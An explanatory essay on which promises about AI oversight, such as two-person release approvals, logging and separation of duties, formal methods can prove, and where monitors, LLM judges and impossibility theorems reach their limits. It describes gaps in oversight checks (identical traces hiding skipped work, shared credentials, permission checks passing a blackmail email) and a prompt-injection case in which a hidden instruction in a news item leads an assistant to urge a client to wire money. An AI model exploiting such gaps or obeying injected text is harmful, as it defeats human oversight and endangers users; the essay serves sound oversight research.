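# Which guarantees about AI oversight can be proved by machine, and which cannot

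## Oversight promises and what it means to check them by machine

AI oversight is how people, or software acting for them, keep control over what an AI system and its developer do. Much of it consists of *oversight processes*, the steps by which people or software review, permit, record and stop what an AI system or its developer does. For example, before a new model is released, one person assesses its risks and another approves the release. Once the model is in use, a program records its actions and blocks the ones it may not take. Organisations make promises about these processes to customers, regulators and the public, such as that no model is released without two approvals.

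A computer can check some of these promises with the certainty of a mathematical proof, using techniques from a field called formal methods. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe the field as centrally about proof: engineers state precisely what a system must do, then use algorithms to search for a proof that it does. Chip designers do this routinely. Its use on AI oversight is much newer, and it suits some promises far better than others.

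### A release, written as events

Take a laboratory with a simple rule. It releases a model version only after someone has written a risk assessment and two people have approved, and it logs every step. Dana writes the assessment of version 7; Amara and Ben approve it. The record then looks like this:

1. assess(version 7, Dana)
2. approve(version 7, Amara)
3. approve(version 7, Ben)
4. release(version 7)

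Each line is an *event*, a record of one thing that happened with whatever details the designers chose to keep. Working designs keep more details. For example, in *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a scheme for checking what AI agents have done, every event has eighteen fields, including who acted, what changed and a digital signature. The ordered list of events is a *trace*.

The *state* of a process is the values of its variables at one moment. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (Lampson, 2020) uses this definition for systems in general. The laboratory needs only three variables per version: whether an assessment exists, the set of people who have approved, and whether the version has been released. At the start, these are no, the empty set, and no. After Amara approves, they are yes, {Amara}, and no.

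We still need to specify which steps are possible. Anyone may assess at any time. An approval requires an assessment and adds the approver's name to the set. A release requires an assessment and at least two names in the set. The variables and steps form a *formal model*, a mathematical description that we can prove things about. The model omits nearly everything about the laboratory, including whether Dana is competent and whether Amara read past the first page.

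The *specification* is the formal statement of what is to be proved. For the two-approvals rule it is, for every version v:

released(v) ⇒ assessed(v) and |approvers(v)| ≥ 2

The arrow means "if … then", and the bars count the names in the set. A condition that must hold in every state the process can reach, like this one, is an *invariant*. Seshia and colleagues list one more ingredient, a model of the environment. For the laboratory, this model can be very pessimistic, with staff and software free to attempt any step, in any order, as often as they like.

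*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) gives the standard way to prove that a condition holds for every possible order of steps, which is to show that it holds at the start and that no single step can break it. The condition holds at the start because no version has been released. An assessment can only change a no to a yes, and an approval can only add a name, so neither can break the condition. A release can happen only when two names are already there. These four observations prove that the invariant always holds, in all of the infinitely many possible traces.

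Suppose the laboratory now lets people withdraw an approval. If Ben withdraws his after version 7 is released, the set shrinks to {Amara} while the version is still public, and the invariant fails. It is unclear whether the laboratory has broken its promise, because "two approvals" might mean two at the moment of release or two that stand for as long as the model is in use. Someone has to choose between these meanings. Lampson warns that people who translate prose into mathematics usually find they have overlooked many details. Finding those details is much of the value of the exercise, even if nobody finishes the proof.

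### Safety properties and liveness properties

Lamport's paper also divided the properties one might want to prove into two kinds. A *safety property*, such as "no release without two approvals", states that something forbidden never happens. A *liveness property*, such as "every assessed version eventually gets a decision", states that something required eventually happens.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends just repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. Write σ for an execution and σᵢ for its first i states. Then P is a safety property if every execution that violates it has gone irreparably wrong by some definite point:

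if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β

P is a liveness property if no beginning is ever hopeless:

for every finite beginning α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P

Therefore, no log, however long, can show that a laboratory has violated a liveness property. A version that has waited six years for a decision might get one tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any promise about individual traces splits into these two parts.

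A promise with a deadline is a safety property, because a trace that breaks it does so at an identifiable moment. "Every assessed version gets a decision within thirty days" is broken when day thirty ends without a decision. Lampson thinks safety is usually the part that matters, since "eventually" is not much use to anyone who is waiting. If an organisation promises only eventual review, an auditor has little chance of ever catching it breaking that promise, whereas a deadline gives the auditor a date to check against.

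"Safety property" is a technical term that has nothing to do with harm. A rule that release notices go out only on Tuesdays would be a safety property. The laboratory could prove that its two-approvals rule holds and still release, with both approvals, a model that helps people build weapons. Lampson writes that "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec." Similarly, a laboratory that never releases anything satisfies every safety property about releases.

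### Three ways of checking

The most general way to check a property by machine is to prove it outright. In a *proof assistant*, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Much of the 2026 work on AI agents uses a proof assistant called Lean, which *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) introduces as a theorem prover with a small trusted kernel. Lamport's argument about the start and the steps, written in Lean, would cover any number of versions and staff. A *verifier* automates more of the work. The user supplies the rules, and the tool looks for a proof or a flaw. Cedar, Amazon Web Services' language for access rules, comes with one. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule that applies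 only to customers who are both gold tier and platinum tier. No customer is both, so the rule can never permit a refund, and the tool detects this from the formula alone. A proof establishes the property only as stated, and only for the system as modeled. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), which contains a Lean proof about agents' permissions, notes that Lean does not show that an approval service records its ledger correctly. The ledger belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved.

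*Model checking* replaces the argument with exhaustive search. The tool starts from the initial state and follows every possible step from each state it reaches until it finds no new ones, testing the invariant in every state. For one version and three possible approvers, the laboratory's three variables allow 32 combinations of values, of which the process can reach 13, few enough to check by hand. When a check fails, the tool usefully outputs a counterexample, a trace that leads to the violation. If a programmer had typed "at least one name" where the rule needs two, the output would be assess, approve, release, which shows a release after only one approval. However, the number of reachable states grows exponentially with the number of versions. Ten versions under the same rules have 13 to the tenth power, about 138 billion. Designers therefore check small models, and an ordinary search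 of a model with three approvers does not by itself prove anything about a laboratory with thirty.

A *runtime monitor* checks a process as it runs and blocks any step that would break the rule, but it doesn't prove anything in advance. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gives the example of a monitor with two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Once a program has read a file, the monitor blocks any attempt to send a message. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, and not even all of those, because they can use only the run so far, and not the future or the runs that might have happened instead. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a monitor for company AI agents that denies an action if any matching rule prohibits it. Otherwise, the monitor sends the action to a person if a rule calls for review, required evidence is missing or no rule matches.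 It allows everything else. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log can't replace a monitor, because it records events only after they happen, when it is too late to block them.

Designers combine these methods, most often by proving something about the monitor. One example is *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions with a core verified in Lean. Some of its proofs are about the checking functions that run, while others are about companion models of those functions and so provide weaker assurance about the running software.

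### Why the question matters in 2026

Smith (2026) recalls that formal proof was long too expensive for almost everyone. His article, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, reports how Anthropic and the company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of those libraries' compiled code. In November, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents produced machine-checked proofs about the core encryption code of the messaging service Signal. These proofs cover only the security properties that the team specified, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security specifications* (2026). Choosing which properties to prove is the harder job when machines can write the proofs.

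Demand has grown too, because AI agents now take actions (payments, code changes, emails) faster than people can approve them one by one. Watson (2026), in the NVIDIA research note *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, starts from the problem that permission review breaks down at the scale at which agents operate. AWS warns of approval fatigue where human sign-off is the main control. Kumar and Jha (2026) argue in *The Missing Layer* that most deployments lack the specification itself. They imagine a financial firm whose assistant summarises a news item in which an attacker has hidden an instruction. The assistant then drafts an email urging a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. They write that software could have prevented this by enforcing a rule that news may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations. Enforcing that rule looks harder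 than they suggest, because something still has to decide which sentences count as recommendations.

Companies already sell products on the strength of such proofs. The AWS article on Cedar refers to "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended", while Disrupts' *AWS Greenlight brings mathematical proof to agentic AI controls*, on a newer AWS service, promises mathematical certainty about the agents' behaviour. Certainty about a policy does not by itself provide certainty about an agent. Researchers tend to make narrower claims. *PerMIT* (2026), which uses Lean to prove results about the integrity of agents' stored memory, specifies that the check certifies the formal statements but not their match with a deployed system.

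### Four promises about one release

The laboratory might tell the public four things about version 7:

- Two different people approved it.
- The version they approved is the version that went out.
- The laboratory logs every release.
- The risk assessment was adequate.

These promises sound much alike in English, and a company could print them in one paragraph of a safety policy without anyone noticing a difference. The differences become clear when someone tries to write them as formal statements about events.

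The promise about approvers is easy to write as a formal rule. Before any release(v), the trace must contain approve(p, v) and approve(q, v), where p and q are different people. If Amara approves v twice, the trace has two approval events but only one name, so the check fails, as it should.

A label such as "version 7" cannot prove that the approved version is the released one, because someone could alter the file and keep the label. The usual remedy is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. Each approval event records the hash of the file the approver reviewed, the release event records the hash of the file that was released, and the rule requires the hashes to match. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved, and they include the hash comparison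 in the check that runs just before an irreversible action.

The logging promise is that every release event has a log entry with the same fingerprint, so writing a log entry must also count as an event. All three promises are now conditions on which events occurred, in what order, who performed them and on which object. It seems a proof assistant, a model checker or a monitor could check such conditions.

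The promise about adequacy is hard to formalize. The trace contains an event for the assessment, with Dana's name, a time and the fingerprint of her report. A designer can write adequate(report) into the specification, and Lean will accept the symbol, but someone must still define when it is true, and none of the recorded fields provides a definition. Dana might have spent six weeks testing version 7 and written up what she found, or she might have changed the date on last year's report and filed it the same afternoon. The assessment events in these two cases could be identical except for the fingerprint, a string of characters that doesn't indicate the report's quality.

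## Where the line between provable and unprovable promises falls

The laboratory can prove its promise about approvals but not its promise about adequacy. "Two different people approved version 7" is a *structural property*, meaning that its truth depends only on which events occurred, in what order, who performed them and on which object. A *semantic property* depends on what a document, decision or action means, or on facts outside the record. Whether Dana's risk assessment is adequate depends on both.

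Even a better tool cannot check adequacy if it sees only the record.

### Two releases with the same record

Write h for the full history of a release, meaning everything that happened, whether or not anyone logged it, and R(h) for the trace it leaves. A promise P is true or false of each history. A checker that sees only the trace can decide P only if histories with the same trace always agree about P:

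R(h) = R(h′) ⇒ P(h) = P(h′)

The argument that adequacy fails this test has three premises:

1. The checker receives the trace and can compare the names, times and fingerprints in it. It receives nothing else.
2. Two histories can leave the same trace even though the assessment is careful in one and copied in the other.
3. A checker that receives the same input twice returns the same verdict.

It follows that the checker is wrong about at least one of the two histories. (A checker that tosses coins can't be reliably right about both.)

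The second premise needs an example, because a careful report would normally differ from a copied one and so have a different fingerprint. Last year Dana assessed version 6. This year, in one history, she spends six weeks testing version 7, gets the same results, and reuses last year's text with a new date. In the other history, she runs no tests and files the same text with the same new date at the same moment. The two files match byte for byte, so their fingerprints match, as does every event in the trace. Storing the full report in the log would not distinguish the two histories, because the text is the same.

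The report is equally true in both histories, since version 7 is the same file in each. This shows that adequacy has at least two parts. Dana must have been careful, which depends on what she did, and her conclusions must be correct, which also depends on the outside world. Suppose the report assumes that customers will use version 7 to answer billing questions. If one customer has secretly arranged to connect it to a hospital's prescribing system, that assumption is false, but the trace is the same as it would be without that customer.

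The argument also applies to the promise about approvals. If Amara knows Ben's password, she can approve under both names, and the trace will look the same as if Ben had approved himself. The laboratory can therefore prove only that two different accounts approved. To conclude that two people approved, it must assume that each account has one user. It can put that assumption in the trusted base, test it separately and rely on it for every release. Adequacy can't be proved this way, because the laboratory would have to assume that filed assessments are adequate, which is the promise itself.

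McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, proves something close to this argument in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. His check uses only the kind of action a program requests. He gives two short programs whose first request is the same kind of memory operation, although one then stops and the other loops forever, so the check can't distinguish them. McCann presents this as a consequence of Rice's theorem, which limits what algorithms can decide about programs. But the check fails because it doesn't examine the programs themselves, and anyone who reads them can see which one stops.

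A checker can still be right most of the time. If 95% of assessments are careful, a program that always prints "careful" is right 95% of the time. The argument also doesn't apply to a person who goes beyond the record by questioning Dana or running the tests again.

### Rules for software and rules for people

Businesses had this problem long before AI laboratories did. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) sets out nine rules for protecting the integrity of business data. The computer system applies four of them, the *enforcement rules*, automatically. For example, only approved programs may change protected data, and each user may run only the programs listed for that user. The other five, the *certification rules*, require people to certify, among other things, that each approved program leaves valid data valid, that the lists of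 permissions keep duties properly separate, and that the log holds enough information to reconstruct what happened.

In the laboratory, software can enforce that only the release tool publishes models and that only listed staff run it. Someone still has to certify that the tool works as intended and that the list of staff is sensible. Clark and Wilson wanted as few certification rules as possible, because certification is complex and error-prone, and people must repeat it whenever a program changes.

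Machine proof has since taken over part of the certifiers' work. Lamport's method can show that a program keeps valid data valid, once someone has defined "valid". It helps much less with another certification rule, which requires programs that take in outside data to either turn it into valid data or reject it. For example, a program can reject a risk assessment with an empty field, but a person still has to judge a complete one.

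### Rice's theorem and the permission check

Even a checker that sees everything relevant may be unable to compute the answer. Suppose the laboratory wants to vet the programs that an AI agent writes before they run, and the checker can read all of the code. Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

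The proof relies on the halting problem. Turing showed that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Any harmless program can be extended so that it deletes the laboratory's logs after it finishes. The extended program deletes the logs if and only if the original stops, so an algorithm that could always predict deletions would solve the halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. To certify this program as safe, a gatekeeper would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture.

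Rice's theorem concerns algorithms that must answer correctly for *every* program. It does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the libraries that Claude verified. The laboratory's release process poses no difficulty because it has only 13 reachable states per version.

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that oversight can also work without predicting what a program will do. In his design, a program can compute anything but cannot act directly. To send an email, it must submit a request, a piece of structured data that names the action, and a separate component checks whether the requester has permission. This check looks up the permission in a finite list, so it always ends in a yes or a no. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the check examines only the request, not the program that produced it. McCann notes that operating systems already separate requests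 from actions in this way.

McCann sometimes claims too much for the theorem. He writes that it prevents runtime monitors from determining in general whether a program's next action will break a policy. But a monitor that sees each action before it takes effect, as the one in his own design does, doesn't need to predict it. The permission check also doesn't cover how an agent uses a permission, so an agent allowed to send email passes whether the email is an invoice or a blackmail threat. McCann concedes that a system will faithfully enforce a bad policy if it is given one.

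The supporting proofs appear in McCann's *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), which reports 454 theorems in Rocq about a model of his employer Mashin's workflow system. The main theorem is that every program run inside the governance wrapper satisfies a condition called gov_safe. This condition is weaker than the paper's prose suggests. It tracks a single flag, which is set to "allowed" after any governance check, even one that ends in refusal, and never changes back. A program that made one check, was refused and then acted freely would satisfy gov_safe.

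The main theorem alone falls well short of guaranteeing that each action passed a check. The wrapper itself is stricter, since it checks every request and loops forever after a refusal. McCann also proves separately that a denied request produces no input or output. The trusted base includes the running software, which McCann tested against part of the formal specification on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests. The 188th input exposed a permissions bug, and after he fixed it, the software matched that part of the specification in every test.

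McCann also offers a pen-and-paper proof that no computable function can replace an opaque component, such as an AI model, for every task that needs semantic judgment. He argues that because no algorithm can verify whether an arbitrary program answers correctly, no program answers correctly. This does not follow. He accepts that language models are computable functions, so the argument would rule them out too.

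### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider showed that monitors that check actions one at a time can enforce only safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this result to gates that vet an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Ray requires a gate to block every violation and never interfere with a compliant run. Such a gate exists exactly when the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can tell, from any finite run, whether a violation has already occurred.

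Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, if a policy is not a safety property, some infinite run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still lead to a run that complies. The gate has to allow each step because the run might still comply, so it allows the whole violation. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Blocking a payment may spoil a run that would have complied, but once the gate allows the payment, it can't take the money back. A more powerful monitor that holds each payment in a queue until the confirmation arrives can enforce the rule, so the limit depends on what the monitor can do.

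The thirty-day deadline for decisions is more useful to an auditor than to a monitor, because a monitor cannot stop the deadline from passing. But it can send a warning on day twenty-five, or refuse all other releases until someone decides.

Simple monitors can't check promises about secrecy, because doing so requires comparing different possible runs. Pérez-Acle defines a program as keeping a bit secret if two runs that differ only in that bit publish the same output. Suppose the laboratory promises that its public notices reveal nothing about confidential test results, and then announces a one-week delay. Whether the announcement leaked anything depends on what the laboratory would have announced if the results had been different, and the trace doesn't contain that. The usual remedy is a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. In Schneider's example, the monitor blocks all messages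 once a program has read a file, which also blocks many harmless messages.

All of these results assume the gate can recognise a forbidden action. Ray gives the example of an assistant with three rules: keep transfers to each recipient under a daily cap, send nothing after the user revokes access, and never email personal data to an unapproved recipient. Software can apply the cap and the revocation rule exactly, but only a fallible judge can decide whether an email contains personal data. Ray's guarantee for that rule holds only if the judge's answers are right.

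### More evidence, better judges, simpler systems

Recording more partly answers the identical-records argument. If the testing software signs an event for every test it runs, including the fingerprint of the model it tested, the laboratory can require such events for version 7 before it accepts an assessment. Dana can then no longer skip the tests and leave the same trace. This makes part of a semantic promise structural, and laboratories should probably do much more of it. But the trace still doesn't show whether these were the right tests, whether Dana interpreted them sensibly, or that the customer with the hospital contract exists.

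The extra evidence also has to be true. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules that draw finer distinctions depend on trace content that an attacker can write to. Signatures only partly solve this. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish proof that a key holder signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the effect, and argue that more cryptography cannot supply proof of intention.

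A more ambitious response is to let an AI model read the assessment and decide whether it is adequate. A monitor can then block any release the model has not approved, and the laboratory can prove that the monitor does so. The model's verdict is a proxy for adequacy, so the value of the proof depends on how well the model judges assessments.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) tested four small models as judges of whether chatbot responses complied with rules on matters such as privacy and transparency. There were 49 cases, each with four yes-or-no questions and reference answers. Averaged over three orderings of the questions, agreement with the reference answers ranged from 51.5% for Mistral 7B to 69.1% for Phi-4-mini, compared with 50% expected by chance. Changing the order of the questions reduced Phi-4-mini's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. Mistral 7B scored the same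 in every order, and its stated reasons matched its scores more often than any other judge's, so a laboratory that tested only for consistency would have chosen the judge with the lowest agreement.

Giving each topic to its best judge raised agreement to 72.6%, but Dussert chose those judges using the same cases, which inflates the result. The experiment is weak evidence about the judges a laboratory would use today, because the models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, the margin of error on each topic was at least 15 points, and none of the cases was a risk assessment. A frontier model would probably do much better.

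However, even a better reader could not tell Dana's two reports apart, because their text is identical. Ray makes the general point with a classical result from statistics. For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false alarms, and no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. A judge that reruns the tests or questions Dana escapes this limit because it gains new information. But it is then carrying out its own assessment, and someone will have to ask whether that assessment was adequate.

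Engineers can avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by building systems that are easy to verify instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for AI agents built this way. The user specifies a bad state, and a language model tries either to prove in Lean that the policy never lets the system reach it or to find a trace that reaches it. The test policy has 24 rules and many exemptions, so a person could easily miss a dangerous combination.

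Pérez-Acle shows how a gatekeeper can succeed without deciding whether each program is safe. It needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, and it may reject other safe programs. This approach works when engineers control the design, such as when they confine an agent and verify its container. But they don't control the facts that a risk assessment covers, such as how people will misuse version 7.

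### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several papers from 2026 prove broader limits on verifying AI, but these results depend heavily on their assumptions and do not by themselves show that machine-checked oversight is hopeless.

Pérez-Acle is the most careful about scope. For the rule "never perform a forbidden action", watching a program will eventually reveal any violation, but no proof system with machine-checkable proofs can certify all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. For confidentiality, and for the rule that a program must eventually answer every request, no such system can certify exactly the compliant programs or exactly the violators. These theorems assume programs in a fully general language with no limit on time or memory. With a limit of T steps, all these questions become decidable, although a checker that is always right must sometimes take nearly as long as running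 the program for all T steps.

Pérez-Acle concluded from simulations on 2.2 million random programs that the obstacle arises with adversarial programs rather than typical ones. That is limited reassurance if the AI system writing the programs might be an adversary. However, the theorems concern certifying code before it runs, so they don't apply to a monitor that blocks the forbidden action when the program attempts it.

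Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for verifying alignment can be at once sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system). Alignment here requires the system to behave well on every possible input. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which applies to machines without resource limits. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not such machines, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models, Agarwal relies on results about how hard neural networks are to verify.

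Agarwal also argues that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system might behave well on all of them. This is a sound argument against relying on tests alone, but a verifier can do more than run tests, because Agarwal's definition gives it the whole system. In Agarwal's example, a system with one parameter, θ, outputs 1 when its input exceeds θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests can easily miss the difference between θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06, but a verifier that reads θ can tell immediately whether the system is aligned.

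Agarwal's experiment also uses a verifier that reads a network's weights and calculates bounds on its output over whole regions of inputs. It certified up to 49% of the target region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The verifier became inconclusive because the bounds were too loose, though Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem. The network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it might violate the property somewhere, in which case a full certificate would have been wrong.

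*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects complexity results that apply more directly to neural networks. Checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLU units, a standard component, is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For one idealised type of transformer, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. These are worst-case results too. They give good reason not to expect a general-purpose verifier for large models, but they don't cast doubt on a proof about a table of permissions.

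*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. Its central theorem is that, for certain disruptive kinds of rewriting, no algorithm can determine for every system whether a rewrite leaves the system's safety status unchanged. The paper grants that one fixed, finite system is decidable in principle and that Rice's theorem does not cover structural properties. It still concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

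That conclusion is too strong. A system can keep changing without losing its certificate if it installs an update only with a machine-checked proof that the update preserves the property. Gumbau Mezquita describes such safeguards as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. These sacrifices may well be large, but many organisations would accept them.

### Seven requirements for AI agents

Most real promises have both structural and semantic parts, so separating them is useful. Surapani and colleagues separate them for seven requirements, which they derive from a review of 89 sources on how AI agents get permission to use tools such as databases, email and payment services.

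| Requirement | What it demands | How far formal methods reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Every tool call traces back to a verified chain of people and agents | Formalisable |
| Monotonic attenuation | No one in the chain passes on more authority than they received | Formalisable |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent control can deny or change every call | Formalisable |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can secretly alter the record, and it identifies the people responsible | Formalisable |
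| Explicit delegation | Each grant of authority states its actions, limits and purpose | Partly: the grant exists, but may not express what the person meant |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task does, and the user can revoke it | Partly: the permission expires, but perhaps not when the task ends |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn by combining sources | Hardly |

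The formalisable requirements resemble the laboratory's promises about approvals and logging. For example, runtime enforcement becomes the safety property that no tool call takes effect without passing the control. Surapani and colleagues suggest model checking this property on a finite model of the agent's workflow. They propose formal methods for each requirement but don't carry out the proofs, so calling a requirement "formalisable" is a reasoned judgment. Formalisation also misses part of what these requirements mean. A chain of signatures, for example, can attribute a payment to a person's key without showing that the person wanted the payment.

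In one example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The agent may spend up to $1,500 and proposes to pay $847. Software can confirm that the price is below the limit, that the user granted the permission and that it is still valid. It can't confirm that the written limits express everything the user meant, since the user might have been willing to pay another $40 to avoid a night in an airport.

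Aggregation bounds are the hardest because every step can be legitimate. An agent with permission to read an employee's calendar and travel expenses might work out from regular trips to a hospital that the employee is ill. In their review, Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the combined use of information according to the original task. Software can track which sources contributed to an output, but not what the output reveals. The laboratory could forbid agents from combining calendars with expenses and prove that this rule holds, but then no agent could check whether a claimed taxi fare matched a real meeting.

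## Approvals, their order and the separation of duties

"No release without approval" is one of the easiest oversight promises to formalise, but the obvious formula allows several releases that the laboratory would want to forbid. A practical way to find them is to look for a trace that satisfies the formula but should be forbidden, repair the formula and look again.

### Repairing the formula

The invariant for the two-approvals rule only counted names in a set. Withdrawals and time limits need a notation for what happened when. Basin, Klaedtke and Müller (2010), in *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, use such a notation for business rules. One of their rules requires a manager to approve each report at most ten days before an employee publishes it. Two operators are enough for the laboratory:

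- "once A" is true if A is true now or was true at some earlier point in the trace.
- "A since B" is true if B was true at some point and A has been true at every later point up to now.

The obvious formula must hold at every point in the trace, for every version v:

release(v) ⇒ once ∃p approve(p, v)

The symbol ∃p means "there is a person p such that". A single approval satisfies this formula, but the laboratory promised two, and Amara approving twice must not count:

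release(v) ⇒ ∃p ∃q (p ≠ q and once approve(p, v) and once approve(q, v))

Suppose Ben built version 7 and submitted it for release. If he and Amara approve it, the formula holds even though Ben has approved his own work. The laboratory can bar anyone who submitted or assessed a version from approving it. Barring Dana is optional, since she didn't build version 7, but as an approver she would be relying on her own risk assessment. The rule covers only people whom the trace records as submitting or assessing the version, so if a colleague submits the file for Ben, Ben can still approve it.

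Every event also has to use the file's hash, f, instead of the label v. With the hash, if Ben changes the file after both approvals, the new file has no assessment or approvals, so the laboratory has to start again even if he only corrected a spelling mistake.

The order of the earlier events matters too. Both approvers could sign on Monday and Dana could file her assessment on Tuesday, minutes before the release. An approval should therefore count only if an assessment of the same file existed when the approver signed.

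If Amara withdraws her approval on Tuesday and the release goes out on Wednesday, the formula still holds, because "once" ignores everything that happened after the approval. "Since" does not:

not withdraw(p, f) since approve(p, f)

Basin, presenting the 2010 work, uses the same pattern to define one person as another's manager if that relationship has started and has not ended since. If Amara approves again after withdrawing, her approval counts again. If Ben withdraws after a release, he does not violate the formula, because it restricts only release events. A laboratory that wants approvals to stand for as long as a model is in use needs a separate rule about taking models down.

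The last problem is that conditions can change. Amara approves a release to twenty test customers, provided that nobody has found a serious security flaw. The release tool might then publish the model to everyone, which changes the terms. Or the terms might stay the same while an engineer reports a serious flaw the next morning. To cover both cases, every approval and every release records its terms, c, and the terms must match and still hold at the moment of release. With a ten-day limit on the age of approvals, the final formula is:

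release(f, c) ⇒ met(c) and ∃p ∃q (p ≠ q and stands(p, f, c) and stands(q, f, c) and not author(p, f) and not author(q, f))

It uses three abbreviations:

- met(c) is "not lapse(c) since confirm(c)". Someone has confirmed that the terms hold, and no later event records that they have lapsed.
- stands(p, f, c) is "not withdraw(p, f) since (approve(p, f, c) and once ∃a assess(a, f))", where the approval is at most ten days old. Person p approved exactly this file on exactly these terms, after someone had assessed the file, and has not withdrawn since.
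- author(p, f) is "once (submit(p, f) or assess(p, f))". Person p submitted the file or assessed its risks.

A release is allowed only if its terms still hold and two different people, neither of them an author, have given approvals that still stand. The clause about terms is the weakest, because it depends on someone recording a lapse. If the engineer mentions the flaw in conversation but nobody records it, met(c) remains true.

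The formula refers only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate it when someone requests a release and block the release if the formula is false. An auditor can also check old logs against it. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes software that checks logs against formulas of this kind. In a study with Google, researchers used it to check two years of logs, which they split up and processed in parallel. The logs held more than 26 billion events, far more than a laboratory's release log would.

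### Are there enough people to approve?

Excluding authors from approving is an example of *separation of duties*, which divides a sensitive process among several people so that no one can complete it alone. The strictest form in Basin's presentation forbids anyone to hold two conflicting roles, such as author and approver. A looser form lets people hold both roles as long as they never use both on the same object. The laboratory's formula is the looser kind, so Ben can submit version 7 and approve version 8.

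The looser form suits small teams, but ordinary permission systems don't handle it well. Mossakowski, Drouineaud and Sohr point out in *A temporal-logic extension of role-based access control covering dynamic separation of duties* that standard role-based access control, which grants permissions according to people's jobs, cannot express it. Whether Ben may approve a file depends on what he has already done to that file, not on his job.

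Every such rule reduces the number of people who can do the next step, and a strict enough set of rules leaves nobody. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012), in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, study how to detect this. A *plan* assigns one person to every step. Given a list of who may perform each step and constraints on who may perform particular combinations of steps, the *workflow satisfiability problem* is to find a plan that uses only eligible people and satisfies every constraint, or to show that none exists.

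Suppose the laboratory has four employees and splits its two approvals into one for safety and one for security:

| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Submit the file | Ben (security engineer), Eli (engineer) |
| Assess the risks | Dana (risk analyst), Amara (head of safety) |
| Approve for safety | Dana, Amara |
| Approve for security | Ben, Amara |

The two approvers must be different people, and neither may have submitted the file or assessed the risks. Each of the four steps has two candidates, so there are 16 possible plans. If Dana assesses the risks, only Amara can approve for safety. That leaves Ben to approve for security, so Eli must submit the file. If Amara assesses the risks, Dana must approve for safety, and Ben and Eli have the same roles as before. Only these two plans are valid, and both need all four people, so the laboratory cannot release anything while Eli is on holiday.

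The approval process can also get stuck when everyone is at work. If Ben submits the file on Monday, he breaks no rule, but no valid plan remains, and the staff may not notice until they look for a security approver on Friday. Crampton and colleagues describe how software can prevent this. Before anyone takes a step, the software sets that person as the only candidate for it, does the same for whoever completed each earlier step, and checks whether a valid plan still exists. It would then block Ben's submission and leave the job to Eli.

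A stuck process never violates the approval formula, but it weakens oversight because people who cannot finish legitimate work within the rules will probably start sharing passwords or asking for exceptions.

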